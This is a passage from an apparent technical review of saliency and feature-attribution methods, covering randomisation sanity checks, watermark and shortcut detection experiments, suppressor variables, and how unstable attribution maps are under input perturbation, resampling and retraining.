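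Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a range of other methods that alter the backward pass, including several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and found that all except DeepLIFT largely ignored the later layers. PatternAttribution failed this test even though it had resisted the hidden cat in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, so stability under one irrelevant change doesn't make a method faithful.

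Rules that pass back only positive relevance multiply it at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting point in nearly the same direction. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. Three layers down, the split is 0.504 to 0.496 if all the relevance starts on the left, and 0.496 to 0.504 if it all starts on the right. The starting neuron, which stands for the choice of class, barely affects the result. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues got practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The basic relevance rule avoids this problem because, in simple ReLU networks, it gives the same result as gradient times input. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline, avoids it because it lets positive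 and negative relevance mix.

### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains one digit and nothing else. The correct map for a trained network lies on the digit, but a random network also has only the digit to respond to, so its map may rightly lie there too. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show a single object in the centre. In that case similar maps are a fact about the task and don't count against the method. (The shuffled-label test has the same weakness on MNIST, since a network that memorises random labels must still tell the images apart by their digits.)

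They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random network responds to. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In the third, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, and trained a network to name the one from the first group. Its accuracy was about 77%. When one of the two photographs showed an espresso, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods pass on these tasks.

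This is a good reason not to reject a method because of its results on MNIST, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and it is compatible with partial recovery of the input. If the convolutional layers learn to filter out the second photograph, a method that redraws whatever passes through those layers will leave it out. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks. They did not try randomising only the top layers or compare one network's maps for two different classes, the tests on which guided backpropagation had done worst.

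Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a conflict between two kinds of test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The other test, which randomises the model's weights, ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order.

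Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower, still trained layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay dominant. For example, two equally large groups of neurons, one at least ten times as active as the other, might connect to a neuron in the next layer with random weights. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing as much, according to a formula Binder and colleagues proved. In residual networks, which have connections that carry a layer's input around its weights, randomising one layer may barely change the output. In their tests on ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly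 correlated, and if the output has hardly changed, a faithful map shouldn't change much either.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute the part about strong activations. In the upper layers of VGG-16, they started the backward pass from only the weakest tenth of the active neurons and got the same maps as from the strongest tenth. They extend the geometric argument of Nie and colleagues to positive-only relevance propagation and other methods, and show that it only requires the random weights to point equally in all directions. When they deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, much of the picture disappeared. Both accounts imply that randomising the weights changes these methods' maps less than most other damage to the network would.

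Binder and colleagues also found a fault in the measurement. At each patch, SSIM multiplies a comparison of the two maps' average scores by a fraction that measures how far the scores vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the two maps in the patch, and $c$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the whole product is close to zero. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that produced new noise each time would do almost perfectly on the test. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their results. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to randomisation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

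### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, while the results for guided backpropagation and positive-only relevance propagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods.

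The efficient version drops the comparison of pictures. It measures how disordered the scores are before and after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the possible values. A random network should give a map with higher entropy, so a larger $q$ is better. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. No method ranked first for every combination of network and dataset, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation ranked below pure noise.

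Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliably each version of the test behaves under small and large disturbances. One of the revised versions had the best average in all 16 comparisons, though often by small margins, and no version scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The efficient version can miss changes in where the scores lie, because a histogram doesn't record their positions. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, $q$ would be zero. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, and Hedström and colleagues count this as a pass for every method, including guided backpropagation.

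### What a pass or a fail is worth

Recent work on newer designs has not settled how much change is enough, and the verdict can depend on which measure a researcher reports. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a vision transformer with a built-in importance map and tests it by randomising all the weights. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, which suggests the map failed the test. The top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which suggests it passed. Smooth maps without negative scores tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a variant of relevance propagation on VGG-16. After the last three fully connected layers were randomised, the rank correlation was about 1.00 and the edge-direction measure about 0.99,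 but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measures the distance between the routes that relevance takes back through the network, rather than comparing the maps themselves. This distance separates trained from randomised networks even where their maps look alike. It is useful for studying a method, but users who see only the map can't benefit from a difference that doesn't appear in it.

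A failed test is therefore informative only if the damage changed the output substantially, the image contains more than the one object that any network would respond to, and several measures show that the map stayed the same. In that case, the map can't explain what the damaged layers contributed. For guided backpropagation, the evidence from changing the class and randomising the top layers is strong enough to rule it out as an explanation of why the network chose one class over another. It may still show which parts of the image the early layers let through.

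Passing this kind of test shows much less than failing it. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 convolutional networks and vision transformers. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently bring them closer to the regions that annotators had marked. A map can also depend completely on the weights and explain nothing. For example, a program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and displayed the resulting noise would pass any test that only checks whether the map changed.

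## Do the maps reveal which information the model uses?

Researchers can test whether maps highlight the information a model uses only if they already know what that information is. They can plant a clue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the maps highlight it.

### The horse and the watermark

The best-known success of feature-importance maps involved a clue that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of the image statistically. Both were good at recognising horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already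 extended layer-wise relevance propagation to Fisher vector classifiers. When Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to examine how the Fisher vector classifier handled a photograph of a horse and rider, most of the relevance lay on a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

To test this suspicion, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's decision, and that network's map had highlighted the horse and rider. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the case as evidence that explanations help to find "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that people once believed could count.

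Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program to group the maps of each class by similarity. This revealed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, usually plain blue, that had been added to make their pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they inspected the maps by eye.

### One watermark, three training sets

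The horse classifier did rely on the tag, but that doesn't show why the map highlighted it. The tag was a clue and it was also visually prominent, so a method that highlighted anything bright with sharp edges would have found it too. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated the two possibilities with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the training data:

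- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it was a clue to the answer;
- the same watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so that it carried no information;
- no watermark at all.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version and measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, and it is 0.5 for a network that guesses.

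| Training data | Tested with the watermark as a clue | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as a clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network was most accurate when the watermark was a clue and much less accurate when it wasn't, so it had learned to rely on the watermark. The second network was equally accurate on all three tests.

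Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average importance of a pixel in the whole image, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means that the area was nothing special. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

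| Method | Trained with it as a clue | Trained with it on half of each | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the ratios for the same pictures were all between 0.99 and 1.24. Across the methods, whether the test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the watermark had been a clue or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raises this to between 8% and 31%, but their maps gave the watermark more importance than the other networks' maps did.

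A Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours, gave a ratio of 1.79 on the same cat pictures. Clark and colleagues concluded that these maps depend far more on visual prominence than on what the network has learned.

They also repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The networks were just as accurate. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when it contained the watermark than when it didn't, and so did integrated gradients for the two networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel value, which is large for a bright watermark in the usual encoding and small in the reversed one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as an edge detector does.

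A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version of the training data, half of the animal pictures were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were lightened. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 when lightness was a clue to the class and 0.64 when darkened and lightened pictures were equally common in both classes. For four of the five methods, the share of importance given to the lightness channel depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, whatever the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered pictures only when the network had learned to use lightness.

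The R² figures make the maps look somewhat worse than they are. If a network relies on a watermark, a faithful map should change a great deal when the watermark appears, so a large change isn't itself a fault. It is better to compare how much the watermark adds to the ratio in each network. For integrated gradients on cat pictures, it added 0.78 when the watermark had been a clue and 0.69 when it had been uninformative, a difference too small to notice on a single map. For LRP-αβ, the figures were 1.10 and 0.79. The high ratios for networks that had never seen a watermark may be partly right, since the unfamiliar watermark did lower their accuracy. The ratio also ignores signs, which carry much of the information that integrated gradients contain about the weights.

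Prominence alone doesn't explain the horse case, because the deep network's map of the same photograph did not highlight the tag. Clark and colleagues tested one simple type of network with the methods' default settings, and did not control how much information the animals themselves provided. Still, an auditor who saw a highlighted watermark on one of their maps couldn't have told whether the network had learned a shortcut.

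### Features that help without being informative

Even a perfect account of the model might give importance to something that has nothing to do with the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. Let $s$ be the signal to predict and $d$ a disturbance unrelated to it, and suppose the model sees

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

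The best rule is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so both inputs look equally important, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor.

Suppose $s$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, equally often and independently. When $s = 1$ and $d = -1$, the inputs are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, and the output is 1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and Shapley values under the interventional rule all give $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$, the uninformative input, a score of 1. The conditional rule gives each input ½, because knowing either one alone leaves the expected output at 0 and both are needed to reveal the signal.

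A suppressor can be useful even if it only partly matches the disturbance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case in which the noise in two inputs is correlated but not identical. If the noise has the same spread in both and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear rule gives the uninformative input −0.8 times the weight of the informative one. The paper's medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. In a photograph, the lighting could play the same role, as could a translucent watermark that a network has to subtract to identify the animal underneath.

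Haufe and colleagues regard a high score for a suppressor as an error for nearly every purpose. They propose that a method should, at minimum, assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically related to the target, which they call the statistical association property. They list gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that violate it. A doctor who saw age highlighted might dismiss a sound model or conclude that age affects the disease. A high score for race could mean that a model discriminates, or that it uses race to remove the effect of race from another feature.

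The opposing view is that $x_2$ does affect the output. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output by the same amount, so an explanation that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would misdescribe the model. The choice between the interventional and conditional rules raises the same question, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the answer depends on the application.

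Haufe and colleagues reply that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means. In the real world, a change in $d$ changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and leaves the output unchanged, so the two sides are holding different things fixed. A high score for a suppressor is faithful to the model, but it isn't evidence that the feature predicts the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that the methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which, unlike suppressors, are statistically related to the target and can act as shortcuts. The map alone doesn't show which kind a feature is, but a separate test of whether the feature is related to the target can help.

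### Making the right answer unavoidable

In the cat and dog experiment, the networks could use the animals as well as the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed the first option. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing its brightness or hue. The birds no longer predicted the label, so any network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration.

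Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The maps for these 70 should have placed nearly all the importance in the region that the alteration could affect. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have placed 40% there. SHAP worked best on watermarks. As networks learned to rely on a watermark during training, SHAP gave it steadily more importance, whereas most other combinations of method and alteration showed a weak or noisy trend.

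The maps also tended to miss when a network relied on the absence of a feature. A network can correctly answer "negative" because there is no watermark, but then the picture contains nothing to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted importance assigned to the empty watermark area as correct, but the methods still often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence.

In the same study, the researchers planted clues in beer reviews by changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, again with random labels. A network that combined the words using attention, a set of learned weights, was over 97% accurate, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. The researchers also tested rationale models, in which one part selects some of the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Nearly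 all of these models selected the articles almost perfectly, but when the researchers added other articles that carried no information, the models sometimes selected those too.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested saliency maps on tasks where the answer could depend on several objects. Their images were black squares, 64 pixels wide, that could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. In the simplest tasks the answer depended on one object, such as the large box being present or absent. In the harder tasks it depended on a combination, so that the network might have to check for the large box if the small box was present, and otherwise read the letter. They verified that the network followed the intended rule on new images of every combination of objects.

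On the simple tasks, most methods put more than half of the importance on the right object on average. The exceptions were the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. One version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of objects. On the harder tasks, only a variant of relevance propagation did so, and only for the rule that both boxes had to be present. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from the maps.

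Irrelevant objects drew importance away from relevant ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far short of the halfway mark in its worst case, even on tasks with simple rules. Guided backpropagation and its relatives might be expected to fail because of how they treat the upper layers, but the plain gradient also failed, even though it had passed the randomisation tests.

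### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who receives a faulty model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the artefact to other images switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

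Gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all highlighted the visible tag when the image contained it and the network relied on it. On hand X-rays, these maps had an SSIM similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which did not use the tag, also resembled that ideal map (0.46 to 0.61). On dog photographs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

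If the engineer has only images without the artefact, the maps must reveal the fault in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on such images and concluded that the faulty networks' maps would not alert anyone. Their figures are hard to interpret because most of the similarities between the maps were below 0.45, which is fairly weak. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

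Their study of 200 people gives more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. With no explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

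Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain information that people can't see. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which group a network belonged to, using only integrated-gradients maps. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate for one set of shapes and at least 98% accurate for the other. In the second set, it succeeded even on pictures that had no artefact and belonged to a class the shortcut didn't involve. But it had learned from dozens of networks with the same artefact, and an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut could not supply those networks.

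The program that grouped the aeroplane maps did not need such examples. It could identify an unusual group, but a person still had to recognise the padding and change it to confirm that the network was using it.

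## How much do the maps change when the input or the training run changes slightly?

Researchers have found that a map can change a great deal, even when the prediction stays the same, if they alter the photograph slightly, run the same method again, or retrain the model. An auditor who finds a watermark highlighted on one map may therefore not find it highlighted after any of these changes.

### Changes to the image that nobody can see

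Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. As a control, they moved every value up or down by 8 at random. After these random changes, on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The maps mostly kept their overall shape, so a viewer would see less change than that figure suggests.

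The researchers then searched for more damaging changes of the same size. One version of the search lowered the scores of the most important pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could. Both changed the maps far more than noise did, without changing the label or much affecting the network's confidence. A third version tried to move the highlight to a chosen region, and in a photograph of a trailer truck it moved the highlight to a cloud above the truck. Maps made with integrated gradients were the hardest to change. Maps for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, were more stable than maps for ImageNet.

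Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that each produced the map of a different photograph. They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. In one case, a barely visible change to a picture of a dog gave it the map of a cat picture. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. The manipulation also worked on PatternAttribution, which had passed the hidden-cat test of Kindermans and colleagues.

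### Why the map turns while the score stands still

A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(200x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(200x)$$

Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.0157$, the output rises only from 0 to 0.0157, but the gradient changes sign, from 3 to −1. The ripple is too shallow to affect the output much, but so narrow that it dominates the gradient.

The curvature, or second derivative, is the rate at which the slope changes, and it limits how much the slope can change over a given distance. Here it is never larger than 400, so over a distance of 0.0157 the slope can change by at most 6.3, and it actually changes by 4.

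With thousands of pixels, there is room to move without changing the score at all. The images that share one class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient and leaves the score alone. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

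$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

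As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the sharp corner of the ReLU and the limit becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

Large images make the problem worse. Ghorbani and colleagues considered a model that applies a smooth curve to a weighted sum of the pixels, where the relative change in the gradient is proportional to the change in the sum. Random pixel changes mostly cancel out, but changes that follow the signs of the weights add up. With 150,000 pixel values and weights of equal size, the coordinated change moves the sum almost 390 times as far as a typical random one. It would also affect this model's prediction the most, but in deep networks the direction that most changes the map can be at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction.

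### Running the same method twice

LIME and sampled Shapley values rely on random samples, so they can change even when the input and the model stay the same. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast-cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies per run and selecting the top five of 30 features each time. Only three features appeared consistently in the top five.

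They also used LIME to explain a network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, 600 features in all. Across 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. They compared the runs' top-five lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 0.26 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second.

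The remedy proposed in the same paper is to check, each time LIME selects a feature, whether its lead over the runner-up is large enough to hold if the run were repeated, and to draw more copies if it isn't. This raised the averages for the top five to 1.0 and 0.78. But the program could draw up to 100,000 copies, compared with 1,000 for ordinary LIME, so much of the gain probably comes from the extra copies. If two features matter equally, no number of copies will settle their order.

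With LIME's default settings, sampling more altered copies of a photograph can be nearly useless. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each. The Jaccard index between seeds for the top 20 image segments was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. This happens because LIME by default gives a copy with $m$ segments off a weight of $e^{-16m}$. With 20 segments, a typical copy has ten off and a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one off. The data therefore have little effect, and LIME's complexity penalty pulls all the scores towards zero.

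Tan and colleagues instead draw copies in proportion to their weight, which gives the same scores in the limit, and they report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies. This stability means little at the default setting, where their formula leaves each segment on with a probability of about 0.9999999. All 400 copies would almost certainly be the original photograph, and a regression on identical copies gives the same scores every time without showing which segment matters. Their method also needed fewer samples than LIME at wider settings, which is a more useful result because the copies do differ there.

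Sampled Shapley values depend on which combinations of features the program happens to try and which records it uses to fill in absent features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan application that a model confidently refused. In one run, the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration ranked highest. In a second run on the same model and applicant, savings, checking account status and credit history ranked highest. Each run filled in absent features from 100 background records, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials.

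Better sampling reduces some of this instability. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) pairs every sampled set of features with its complement, which reduces the variation between runs. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps, and gets very accurate average estimates from 256 samples in its example. The instability caused by the choice of background records is harder to reduce. Hwang and colleagues found that a method for choosing representative records left the rankings about as unstable as choosing records at random. Replacing the records with cluster centres made the runs agree more closely, but the scores could then differ sharply from those based on the full training set. As with a change of baseline, the scores describe a different comparison.

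Whether the remaining noise affects a ranking depends on how close the scores are. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove a limit for two scores that vary independently from run to run. The chance that a run reverses their true order is at most

$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average scores and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 0.01. If their averages differ by 0.05, at least 92% of runs get the order right. If they differ by 0.02, the guarantee drops to 50%. Four times as many samples would typically halve the standard deviations, which raises it to 87.5%.

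### Training the same model twice

If two columns of a table are identical, a model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as a model that uses only the second, but a faithful explanation gives all the importance to the first column for one model and to the second for the other. Real columns are seldom identical, but when two are strongly correlated, a model can rely on either, and the random seed used in training may determine which.

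Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models from different seeds. They expect the true share to be higher, since their test often missed mild instability. They give an example from lending, where income and the ratio of debt to income are often strongly correlated. Across retrained models, each can rank first about half the time, and the reason given in a refusal letter would change with the ranking. Their rankings average each feature's importance over many records, though, so these figures don't show how often an individual applicant's reasons would change.

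For individual predictions, Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the model and rerunning the explanation. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their small datasets, of 392 and 988 records, while rerunning caused more on the large ones, of about 45,000. Explanations varied even when the model was very confident. A lender with few records may therefore gain little from more careful sampling when computing explanations, because retraining the model could still change them.

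Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, and report that this brings reversals below 1% and leaves features that play the same role tied. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the particular model that refused the applicant. A model's builder can also deliberately alter both its feature-importance maps and its visualisations without changing its ordinary behaviour.

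### Is the map unstable, or the model?

A map can change without being wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues say their results don't show that gradient maps are broken, because each map is correct for its own image and the fragility comes from the network. In the sine example, 3 and −1 are both correct. Similarly, when a model is retrained, each ranking can be right about its own model.

This defence doesn't apply to sampling noise. If two runs of KernelSHAP disagree about the same model and input, at least one gives a poor estimate of the scores that the full background data would give.

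Even where the defence works, a slope that reverses between two images nobody can tell apart is a poor guide to why the network recognises that kind of image. Ghorbani and colleagues mention a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the highlighted area depends on noise that nobody can see, the map may be perfectly faithful to the network and still be no use for that decision.

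### What stability costs

Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, removes the ripple in the sine example. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the average slope is 1.00 at both points, which is the slope of the underlying trend but not the function's slope at either point.

Smoother activations have a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of every ReLU, using a $\beta$ of about 1. This roughly restored the original map for the photographs they had altered. It needs only one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Someone who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. But the map describes the softplus copy rather than the original network that made the prediction.

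Training the network with softplus from the start removes this mismatch. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, combined it with weight decay, which discourages large weights, and with a direct penalty on curvature. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the test images, and measured the correlation between the maps before and after:

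| Method | Original network | Network trained for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Relevance propagation, positive-only | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate settings did little harm to accuracy, which reached 88% at best, and some weight decay even improved it. Strong weight decay reduced accuracy drastically, and a very small $\beta$ or a heavy curvature penalty also lowered it. Stability is a poor basis for choosing a method, because the two most stable methods in the table largely ignore a network's upper layers. Their maps mostly redraw the image, so they change little when the image changes little.

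In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) first used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail. This made gradient maps more stable under noise and concentrated them on fewer pixels, but the maps also changed more relative to the change in the class scores. To counter this, the researchers blurred the network's internal feature maps after an early layer and added the result to the unblurred feature maps. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and how much the gradient maps change relative to the change in the class scores (lower is better). ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

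| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

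Smoothing made the maps even more stable under noise, but on the measure in the table it only partly reversed the worsening caused by adversarial training. Other filters sometimes did better. On ImageNette, a filter that averages neighbouring values lowered the figure to 2.52, below the figure for ordinary training.

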